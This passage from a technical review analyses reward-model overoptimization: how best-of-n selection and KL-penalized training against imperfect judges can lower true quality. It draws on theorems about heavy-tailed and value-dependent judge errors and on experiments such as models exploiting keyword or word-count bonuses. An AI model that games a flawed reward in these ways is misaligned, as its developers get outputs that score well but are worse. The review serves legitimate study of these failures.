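However, taking a majority vote among judges can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this happens whenever voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

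Drawing more outputs is different again from collecting more verdicts on each. Suppose a system draws N outputs, asks for one verdict on each, and returns a random one of those approved. If a is the probability that an output is both good and approved, and s the probability that it is approved, Iyengar shows that the system returns a good output with probability

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

In the example, a is 0.16 and s is 0.249. The probability is 0.16 for one draw and about 0.61 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.64. More draws make it more likely that an output passes, but they do not change the mix of outputs that pass. Quality levels off instead of falling because the system cannot use a yes-or-no verdict to rank a persuasive output above a good one that has also passed.

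### Why calibration prevents the decline

This suggests a general condition under which optimizing a score is safe. Let g(s) be the probability that an output is good given that its score is s, for one prompt and under the base model. Now reweight the outputs by any positive function w of the score alone. Among the outputs with score s, the new probability of a particular output y is

π0(y|x) w(s) / Σ π0(y′|x) w(s) = π0(y|x) / Σ π0(y′|x)

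where both sums run over the outputs y′ with the same score. The factor w(s) cancels. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the share of good ones among them is still g(s). In the notation of expectations, E[G | s] is the same before and after.

Optimization can therefore change quality only by moving probability from some scores to others. For the exponential tilt, write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means harder optimization. The probability of a good output then changes at the rate

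dP(good)/dλ = Cov(g(s), s)

where the covariance is taken under the current, already tilted distribution. The formula follows because a small increase in λ changes the probability of each score in proportion to how far that score lies above the current average. If g never falls as the score rises, the covariance cannot be negative, and quality cannot fall however large λ becomes.

A calibrated judge satisfies this condition. If 30% of the outputs it scores 0.3 are good, and 80% of those it scores 0.8, then g(s) = s. Exact conditioning on an increasing function of its score cannot cause overoptimization. The guarantee in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* required the reward to equal acceptability for every output. Calibration is a weaker requirement, because the judge may overrate some outputs as long as it underrates others with the same score. For example,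 20% of the outputs it scores 0.8 can be bad if the rest are good. Optimization will not remove the bad outputs, but it will not favour them over good outputs with the same score.

Safety alone requires only that g never falls as the score rises, which is a weaker condition than calibration. Wahi points out that adding a constant to a perfect score makes it numerically wrong but leaves the ranking of outputs intact, so selection works as well as before. In the three-group example, with the approval probability as the score, g is 0 at a score of 0.10, 1 at 0.80 and 0 again at 0.99, and this last drop causes the whole decline. Lowering the top score would fix the problem, but finding that out would require reliable labels for outputs that the judge likes.

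The result covers best-of-n as well. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank all of the base model's outputs for a prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Since only ranks matter, any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order has no effect. They prove that if Q never falls, neither does V, and that V can have at most as many turning points as Q.

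True quality can change direction twice as favourable verdicts accumulate, as the theorem of Gui and colleagues allows. Khalaf and colleagues' simpler rule, that it either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward, is therefore too strong. Suppose the three-group example also contains one output in a million that is good and that the judge always approves. The share of good outputs still rises to 91% and then falls, to well under 1% after 100 favourable verdicts. But after 1,000 it is back at about 70%, because even the persuasive outputs are rarely approved that many times.

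### Calibration for each prompt

A developer who tests a judge will usually pool many prompts. Fine-tuning and best-of-n, however, only ever choose between outputs for the same prompt. A judge can be perfectly calibrated over the pool and still mislead on every prompt in it. Here is an invented case with two equally frequent prompts and two possible scores:

| | Outputs with score 0.28 | Good among these | Outputs with score 0.72 | Good among these |
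|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 10% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Hard prompt | 90% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Both together | 50% | 28% | 50% | 72% |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration, but only because the judge tends to give higher scores to outputs on the easy prompt. Within each prompt, the outputs with the higher score are worse. Strong optimization reduces the share of good outputs from 82% to 80% on the easy prompt and from 18% to 0% on the hard one, so the average falls from 50% to 40%.

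A milder form of this occurs in practice. Iyengar examined a model that scores proposed fixes to software. With all tasks pooled, a correct fix outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 75% when both fixes were for the same task. The average score for a task also correlated (at 0.59) with how often the task was solved. Some of the pooled accuracy therefore came from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two fixes for the same task.

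Checking the ranking within each prompt removes this problem, but ranking accuracy still averages over all scores, while selection depends on the very highest. In the three-group example, the judge errs only on persuasive outputs, so it ranks a random good output above a random bad one 98.75% of the time. If its approval probability is used as the score, best-of-14 returns a good output 83% of the time, but best-of-64 only 53% of the time. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-64 takes about half of its choices from the top 1% of scores. In one of their simulations, the judge ranked pairs correctly 82.8% of the time and best-of-n still ended in a decline.

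A positive correlation between reward and acceptability doesn't guarantee that optimising the reward will improve outputs either. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has three outputs with base probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Under the base model, reward and acceptability are positively correlated, and the reward puts 92% of pairs of different outputs in the right order. As β shrinks, which gives the reward more weight, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 at a β of around 0.035. It then falls to 0.55 at a β of 0.005 and approaches 0.4 as β nears zero. The fall occurs because the rare third output has the highest reward, though only by 0.02.

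A checker with a lower average error rate can even give worse training results. In one version of their arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers that were slightly too high or too low. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side. The checker now made fewer mistakes on the initial model's answers, but training against it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

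Gui and colleagues tested how often real judges fail at the top of the scale, using 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model across mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Failures in the top ranks were rare, and all of them were in programming. In another test, on mathematics problems, the one clear failure appeared when they showed a reward model only the answer, without the question. In that case, best-of-n peaked at n = 4 and had lost about six percentage points by n = 256.

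These results are reassuring for moderate selection on tasks with checkable answers. They are weak evidence about stronger selection, because the first test had only 32 answers per prompt. The paper proves that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of the scores stays practically invisible until n is around 1/δ.

### Where training departs from the posterior

Everything so far concerns exact conditioning, which language models do not perform. Khalaf and colleagues note that sampling exactly from the tilted distribution, one word fragment at a time, would require summing over every possible continuation at each step. Actual training uses a limited number of sampled outputs, so it may never encounter a persuasive output with a base probability of one in a billion, even though that output counts in the exact posterior and dominates it when β is small enough. Imperfect inference can therefore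 protect a model from a bad likelihood. Gupta and Joshi similarly observe that a model too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it.

Exact conditioning leaves equally scored outputs in their original proportions, but Rad and colleagues show that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, does not. In their analysis, the most common of several correct ways to solve a problem gradually crowds out the others, even when the checker is reliable.

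The "python" experiment shows how far training can depart from an exact tilt. The checker gave full reward to every correct answer and to wrong answers that contained the keyword. An exact tilt would have kept these two groups in their original proportions while removing all other wrong answers, so the share of correct answers would have risen steadily for every prompt as β fell. In the actual training run, the checker's error allowed accuracy to collapse. One likely reason is that all prompts share the same weights, so a habit rewarded on problems the model cannot solve can spread to problems it would have got right.

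## What very high scores reveal: theorems on judging errors

Optimizing a score cannot reduce quality if outputs with higher scores are, on average, never worse. This condition is hardest to check at very high scores, where strong optimization ends up and where samples from the base model contain few outputs or none. Several theorems replace the missing data with assumptions about the judge's errors. They split the score of an output into two parts:

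score = true value + error

The true value measures how good the output is, and the error is the amount the judge wrongly adds or subtracts. An output with a very high score must have a high value, a large error, or some of both. Which of these is more likely depends mostly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and on whether good and bad outputs attract errors of the same size.

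### Gaussian values and errors

Suppose that, across the base model's outputs for a prompt, value and error are independent and both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. The value has variance 1 and the error has variance σ². The score then has variance 1 + σ², and its covariance with the value is 1. For normal variables, the expected value at a given score lies on a straight line whose slope is this covariance divided by the score's variance:

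E[value | score = u] = u / (1 + σ²)

If σ² is 1, an output with a score of 2 has an expected value of 1, and one with a score of 10 has an expected value of 5. The judge overrates high-scoring outputs, but a higher score still indicates a better output, so overoptimization does not occur.

The exponential tilt leads to the same conclusion. Its factor exp(score/β) equals exp(value/β) × exp(error/β), and because value and error are independent, the values of the trained model's outputs have the same distribution as if a perfect judge had scored them at the same β. Their average rises to 1/β, while the average error rises to σ²/β. But the error also moves the model further from the base model, to a KL divergence of (1 + σ²)/(2β²) instead of 1/(2β²). With σ² = 1, training gains about 71% of the value it would gain with a perfect judge at the same KL divergence.

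Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. If their covariance is c, the slope becomes (1 + c)/(1 + σ² + 2c). They prove that when value varies more than error, raising the score threshold still increases the average value without limit, even though score and value become uncorrelated among the selected outputs. They call this a benign case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

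The slope is negative only if c is below −1. In that case, higher scores already go with lower values among ordinary outputs, so a modest sample would reveal the problem. Gaussian distributions are reassuring because the highest scores follow the same line as the rest, which is not true of distributions in general.

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution contains its rare large values. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, values above 6 are about 290 times rarer than values above 5, and values above 11 are about 40,000 times rarer than values above 10. Under an exponential distribution, each extra point makes exceeding a level rarer by the same factor, however high the level. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential, so far out in the tail, raising the level by one point typically barely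 changes that probability. A normal variable exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws, while a variable with Student's t distribution and 3 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, does so about once in 4,800.

An output whose value is one point higher needs an error one point smaller to reach the same score. A high score is therefore strong evidence of high value if the smaller error is far more common, but weak evidence if it is hardly more common.

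*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this idea into two theorems about keeping only outputs that score above a threshold t. Both assume that error and value are independent. In one theorem, the error's tail is so light that, as t rises, errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t. The average value of the selected outputs then grows without limit, as long as the value of the base model's outputs has no upper bound.

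To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick any level c. Outputs with a value below c need an error of more than t − c to pass, while outputs with a value above c + 1 pass with any error above t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes negligibly rare compared with the smaller one, so for every c, outputs with a value below c make up a vanishing share of those that pass.

In the other theorem, the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As t rises, the average value of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average, and selection achieves nothing. The proof divides the outputs by value:

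- For outputs of ordinary value, the chance of a large enough error hardly depends on the value, so they pass in nearly their original proportions.
- Outputs that combine a fairly high value with a fairly large error are much rarer among those that pass, because one huge error is likelier than two sizeable contributions.
- Outputs whose value alone almost reaches t are rarer still, because the value has the lighter tail.
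- Extremely bad outputs are too rare to affect the average.

Almost every output that passes a very high threshold is therefore an ordinary one that the judge has hugely overrated. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how score and value correlate among the selected outputs in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation approaches zero and strong if it turns negative. When values lie between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, the average value first rises with the threshold, then drops sharply back to where it started. Outputs of low value need a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the outputs that pass, those of low value therefore tend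 to have higher scores, which makes the correlation negative.

Their analysis suggests that, with such errors, selection can become counterproductive surprisingly early. If score and value have a correlation of 0.99, the risk begins when selection keeps fewer than about 14% of outputs. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A heavy-tailed error does not cause this problem if the value's tail is even heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that, in that case, the score becomes an excellent guide to value among the highest-scoring outputs.

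### Three regimes for best-of-n

Gui and colleagues derive similar limits for best-of-n from their formula for its expected quality. As n grows, this quality approaches the average value at the very top of the ranking. They assume that values are bounded and that errors are independent of value. If the logarithm of the error's density falls at rate λ∗ for very large errors, then the values at extreme scores follow the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(λ∗ × value).

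If the judge's errors are Gaussian, λ∗ is infinite and best-of-n approaches the highest possible value. If they are Laplace, with a density that falls exponentially on both sides with some scale b, λ∗ is 1/b and quality levels off between the base average and the maximum. This plateau is the average value under an exponential tilt of the true value with β = b, so even unlimited sampling with such a judge does no better than KL-penalized training on the true value at that β. If the errors are heavy-tailed, λ∗ is zero, the reweighting disappears, and quality returns to the base average.

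The same score should be read differently depending on the kind of error the judge makes. In an invented example, 20% of outputs are good, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0. The table gives the share of good outputs at each score for three kinds of error, each with scale 1.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
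| 2 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

When the judge's errors follow a Student's t distribution, a score of 2 is better evidence of quality than a score of 50. Gui and colleagues calculate that quality is highest at n = 11 when good and bad outputs are equally common and the errors have 3 degrees of freedom, whether the scale of the errors is 1 or 3.

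They tested the theory in simulations with up to n = 512 draws. Of the 54 main settings, quality rose throughout in 20, clearly declined after a peak in 24, and levelled off or showed no clear pattern in 10. It declined in every setting with Student's t errors and 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theory guarantees that it eventually returns to the average. A more accurate judge delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and value from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32.

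### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Extreme scores are more dangerous under KL-penalized training than under a threshold, because the training depends on how high a score is, not only on whether it passes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base model are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

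In the proof, we raise the probability of scoring above a high level t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average score. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(score > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

For instance, suppose the base model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 10. If t is 1,000, the new model scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If t is a million, it scores above a million in one output in 100,000, with a divergence of 0.0003. Either way, the average score rises by more than 10. With an exponential tail, where the probability is exp(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

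Nearly all outputs stay the same, so the average value hardly changes unless value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can make this change exactly by raising the probability of every output scoring above t by the same factor.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that training could also end with a high score, a large divergence and a high value. They consider a bad outcome likely when developers cap the divergence or hold it at a target. Once a few outputs have enormous scores, the model can make them more extreme without increasing the divergence by letting its other outputs get worse.

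They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, the average value grows without limit as β approaches zero, again provided that values have no upper bound. As in the Gaussian case, the tilt separates into a factor for value and a factor for error. The argument requires exp(error/β) to have a finite average for every β, so the error's tail must be lighter than any exponential.

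Capping the reward rules out the construction with near-zero divergence. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transformation does this because it never exceeds zero. But it leaves the order of outputs unchanged, so thresholds and best-of-n still select the same outputs, and heavy-tailed errors still bring quality back to the base average. Caps can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

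Another option is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which increases more when any output's probability is multiplied by a huge factor. In the example with t at a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18, compared with 0.0003 for KL. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the average score can rise. This limit applies to the judge's score and does not guarantee any true value.

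Zhang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on scores they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10 while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties it rose and levelled off. The transformation doesn't change how the outputs rank, so the harm came from the weight that training gives to extreme scores. Some of the stability under Rényi penalties may reflect weaker optimization, because the Rényi penalty is never smaller than the KL penalty at the same β.

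### The tails of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normal. For 30,000 strings of random word fragments, the Pythia model's scores looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings with a technique developed for attacking language models. Making the best string appear in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, which is nothing like the theorem's gain with little divergence. Both reward models are now old, but Zhang and colleagues still describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove,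 that the errors are light-tailed too.

When Kwa and colleagues deliberately made the errors heavy-tailed, the predicted failure appeared. In simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, value kept rising with n under normal errors, but under lognormal or Student's t errors it usually began to decline around n = 100 to 1,000. They also trained a small language model with a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". At first the model wrote reasonable text that used the word more than normal. Later it filled its outputs with the word, and its score passed a billion, even though the KL penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target.

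Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization, yet it does appear in experiments that check a reward model against a more trusted measure. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on the output's true value.

### Errors that depend on value

Light tails give little protection when errors are larger for some outputs than for others. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which the judge is unbiased at every level of value. Values are normally distributed with variance 1. The error is normally distributed with variance 4 for outputs whose value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others, so the judge scores the best outputs without error.

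However, an extreme score is far more likely to come from a middling output with a large error than from an exceptional output without one. Among the middling outputs, those with values nearest to 1 need the smallest error to reach the threshold, so the average value approaches 1 as the threshold rises. About 16% of the base model's outputs are better than that. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but its conclusion holds because value stays bounded either way.)

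Gui and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian errors whose spread depends on value. At extreme scores, the selected outputs concentrate on the value with the largest spread, even if it is the worst one. The spread affects the log-probability of a score s through a term proportional to s², while the value affects it only through a term proportional to s, so the spread has the larger effect at high enough scores.

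In the example with 20% good outputs, suppose the error's standard deviation is 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. The share of good outputs is then 36% at a score of 1, 17% at a score of 3 and 0.4% at a score of 5. An output chosen at random is far more likely to be good than one with a score of 5.

Gui and colleagues simulated this case by making the judge's errors larger for poorer outputs and varying its overall accuracy. With four of the six judges, quality peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 and then clearly declined. With the least accurate judge, quality fell by 1.94 between its peak and n = 512. No output was more than about 1.73 better than average, so best-of-512 was worse than a random choice.

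Selecting for high scores can favor bad outputs even when the judge's errors average zero and have the same variance at every value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe such a judge, whose errors have heavier tails for worse outputs. If there is no limit to how bad outputs can be, the average value of the selected outputs falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low values. Strict selection then drives the value to its minimum, which is how they define the strong form of the law. In this example, a lighter error tail makes the decline faster, because an error large enough to pass a high threshold occurs almost only when the value is extremely low. So the heaviness of the tail is a poor guide to the damage unless one also knows which outputs receive the large errors.

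### How often real selection fails

The failures that Gui and colleagues found in real reward models on programming tasks fit this account. In six of their 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, all with answers from 2024 language models, the top eighth of scores contained a lower share of correct answers than the whole sample. Only one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise and fall, in which correctness peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, correctness fell from the second draw onwards and was between 8 and 17 points lower by n = 32. The evidence for the remaining two was weaker.

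Incorrect programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often had valid syntax and documentation. They less often included examples or checks of their own results. These are persuasive bad outputs, but the comparison does not establish which features raised the scores.

The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were better than average among those from Llama 3 8B but worse than average among those from Claude 3 Haiku. A developer could therefore test a reward model on one language model's outputs, find nothing wrong, and see it fail on another's.

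In this sample, however, ordinary accuracy tests would have identified the bad judges. The six ranked a correct program above an incorrect one only 39% to 54% of the time, which is close to chance or worse. Across all 65 combinations, ranking accuracy was about as good as the quality of the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help.

The researchers also generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions and scored them with four reward models. There was no statistically clear decline when the models were given both question and answer in the usual format. There was a clear failure when the question was removed, but it largely went away when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept, so the unfamiliar format may have been part of the cause.

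### A small average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on outputs like those in its training data. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, derive a bound that shows how the guarantee from such a test weakens as the model changes. If ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs, its average error on the new model's outputs is at most

√(1 + χ²) × ε

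where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the base model. This term is part of an upper limit on regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value actually obtained.

A simple example shows that the error can reach this upper limit. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge is perfect except on one worthless output, which it rates 1. If the base model produces this output once in a million draws, ε is 0.001. For a model that always produces it, √(1 + χ²) is 1,000 and the average error is 1, which equals the limit. The judge would pass almost any test on the base model's outputs, but optimizing hard for its approval could still yield nothing of value.

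*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result for agents that choose whole courses of action. Unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying the stand-in reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it causes a catastrophe. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximizing some stand-in reward still improves on the present situation, however little information goes into specifying that reward.

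### What real judges satisfy and what samples can certify

Any score can be split into value plus error once value is on the same scale as the score, because the error is defined as the difference between them. The substantial assumption is that the error is independent of the value, and real judges are unlikely to satisfy it. For example, a judge that cannot look up court cases makes its largest errors on answers with invented citations, and these are bad answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and their counterexample shows that requiring only unbiased errors is not enough.

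Scores cannot literally be unbounded either. A model with a cap on output length has finitely many possible outputs, so at least one has the highest score. In the limit of extreme optimization, only the value of the highest-scoring outputs matters, whatever the shape of the tail below them. The theorems are informative before that limit, when scores are far above typical ones but well below the maximum.

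Gui and colleagues prove that no finite test can rule out a later decline. For any best-of-n curve measured up to some n, there is another judge whose curve is almost identical up to that point but later returns to its base average. For example, suppose a judge's errors are Gaussian except on a random one in a million outputs, where they are heavy-tailed. Up to n = 10,000, this changes expected quality by at most 1% of the range of possible values, but with enough draws the quality still falls back to the base average.

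With K labelled outputs per prompt, a developer can estimate the quality of best-of-n up to n = K, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond that. When they used half of the prompts to choose a limit on n, correctness on the other half was about 9 percentage points higher in the six programming cases than when n was always 32. Fine-tuning has no equally simple stopping point, because an exponential tilt with a small β can put most of its probability on outputs too rare to appear in any test sample.

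## Experiments that compare a learned judge with a second measure of quality

The theorems do not establish how real judges behave at scores far above those in any ordinary sample, but experiments can measure this. Researchers optimize a language model against one judge and periodically score its outputs with a gold measure, a second and more trusted measure of quality that the optimization never uses. Overoptimization is visible when the judge's score keeps rising after the gold score has stalled or begun to fall. In most of these experiments the gold measure is a larger reward model, because people could not score so many outputs. An answer key is more trustworthy but exists only for questions with settled answers.

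### The first measured curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a design that later work followed. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, it labelled the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

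The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method, the curves were close to

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the curve's formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

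If a judge's errors are Gaussian and independent of value, value rises linearly with d under an exact tilt. The term containing b therefore measures damage that such errors cannot explain. Best-of-n involves no training, so imperfect training cannot explain the fall under best-of-n either. Somewhere near the top of the judge's ranking, outputs that the judge ranks higher must be worse by the gold measure.

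Larger judges led to higher gold scores, and b changed smoothly with the judge's size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought a substantial gain, but training four times on the same comparisons brought none. On the conditioning account, larger judges and more comparisons improve the likelihood because they make the judge's approval better evidence of the gold model's approval.

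Changing the language model changes the prior instead, and this affected overoptimization much less. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of model. The one with 6 billion parameters started from better outputs than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same. Citing Korbak and colleagues, Gao and colleagues suggest the Bayesian explanation that a larger model may simply be a more accurate prior over what people would write.

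### A penalty that raised only the judge's score

Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the judge's score at any given divergence went up, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping training early would have.

On the conditioning account, the judge's score rose because training came closer to the exponential tilt, which has the highest average score possible at a given divergence. If the score had still been good evidence of quality at that point, quality should have risen too. It did not, which suggests that the likelihood was the problem and that better inference could not fix it.

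This also fits Hilton's argument, in the discussion of Korbak's post, that any sensible limit on how fast a model changes would work about as well as an explicit penalty. But the finding comes from one setup, and the researchers warn that it may depend heavily on the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already discourages large steps away from recent versions of the model.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods because a model in training can drift in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the judge's score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

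### Where best-of-n begins to do harm

Khalaf and colleagues work out how many outputs a developer should draw. If Q(u) is the average true quality at rank u in the judge's scoring, the expected quality V(n) of best-of-n changes with n at the rate

dV/dn = ∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du

Further draws start to do harm when this rate turns negative. The factor 1 + n log u is positive for roughly the top 1/n of ranks and negative below them. At n = 100, further draws therefore help only if the top 1% of outputs have a higher weighted average quality than the outputs ranked lower. Among those lower-ranked outputs, the ones just below the top 1% get the most weight.

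The HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of outputs with both judge scores and gold scores and finds the n at which the rate is zero. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes all n outputs almost equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ reproduces ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, score and true quality have zero covariance among the outputs picked, as with the exponential tilt.

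In one test, the judge ranked outputs correctly except at the top, where the researchers made true quality fall as the score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of outputs, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small judges on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise, and then scored 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts. Where the gold score showed the usual rise and fall as n grew, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. If a judge's scores conflict with the gold measure from the start, the best λ is zero, which means ignoring the judge.

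The correction needs gold scores to set how much weight the judge's evidence should get, and it does not improve the judge itself. It also assumes that quality has at most one turning point, which is not always true.

Best-of-Poisson, a related method, helps developers tell whether a problem comes from the target or from training. It draws a random number of outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. When the scores are converted to evenly spread ranks, the results almost exactly match an exponential tilt, with KL divergences that differ by at most 0.007 at equal average scores. A developer can therefore see roughly what the posterior looks like at different values of β without training anything.

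### Errors about the best outputs and about the worst

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study how the damage depends on which outputs a judge gets wrong. They assume that true quality and the judge's score are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that outputs of equal quality get equal scores. Let q(u) be the quality of the outputs that the judge scores u. Under the exponential tilt, expected quality is then

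∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The KL divergence depends only on β, so judges with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the base model. As β shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the highest scores. A judge that reverses the order of the worst outputs then does almost no harm, while one that reverses the order of the best outputs makes quality rise and then fall. If a judge ranks only the top 10% correctly, quality still comes close to the ideal at moderate divergence.

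Errors about the worst outputs can do the most damage if the judge scores those outputs highly enough, because the weight in the formula depends on the judge's score, not on true quality. The paper concludes instead that overoptimization comes mainly from errors about high-quality outputs. If a judge reverses the order of the best 10% of outputs, expected quality peaks at about 0.925 and then falls only to 0.90, because the outputs it scores highest still come from the best tenth. If a judge's only error is to rank the worst 0.1% of outputs above all others, expected quality peaks at about 0.94, falls to 0.37 at a divergence of 5.9, and then approaches zero.

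The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks one at a time. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by looking for differences between pairs of answers. Rubrics refined with one pair from a strong model were more accurate on pairs of good answers than rubrics refined with one pair from a weaker model (45.8% against 42.2%, counting ties as errors), but slightly less accurate on pairs of poorer answers (66.7% against 67.9%). Qwen3-8B-Base beat a reference model 26.5% of the time after training on health questions with the strong-pair rubrics, and 22.4% of the time with the weaker-pair rubrics. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a varied set of strong models raised the win rate to 34.4%.

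In longer training runs with the unrefined rubrics or those refined only once, performance peaked early and then declined rapidly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and decided the comparisons, so any mistakes it made could have affected both. But the same pattern appeared on the benchmarks HealthBench and PRBench, which use experts' criteria.

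*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar decline. During training on medical questions, the rubric score climbed to 72%, while the score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the benchmark score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested judges trained to imitate an expert model. When a judge learned only the expert's scores, reinforcement learning overoptimized it within 200 steps in every round, even though updates between rounds had restored its agreement with the expert. A judge that also learned the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

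### Two equally accurate judges

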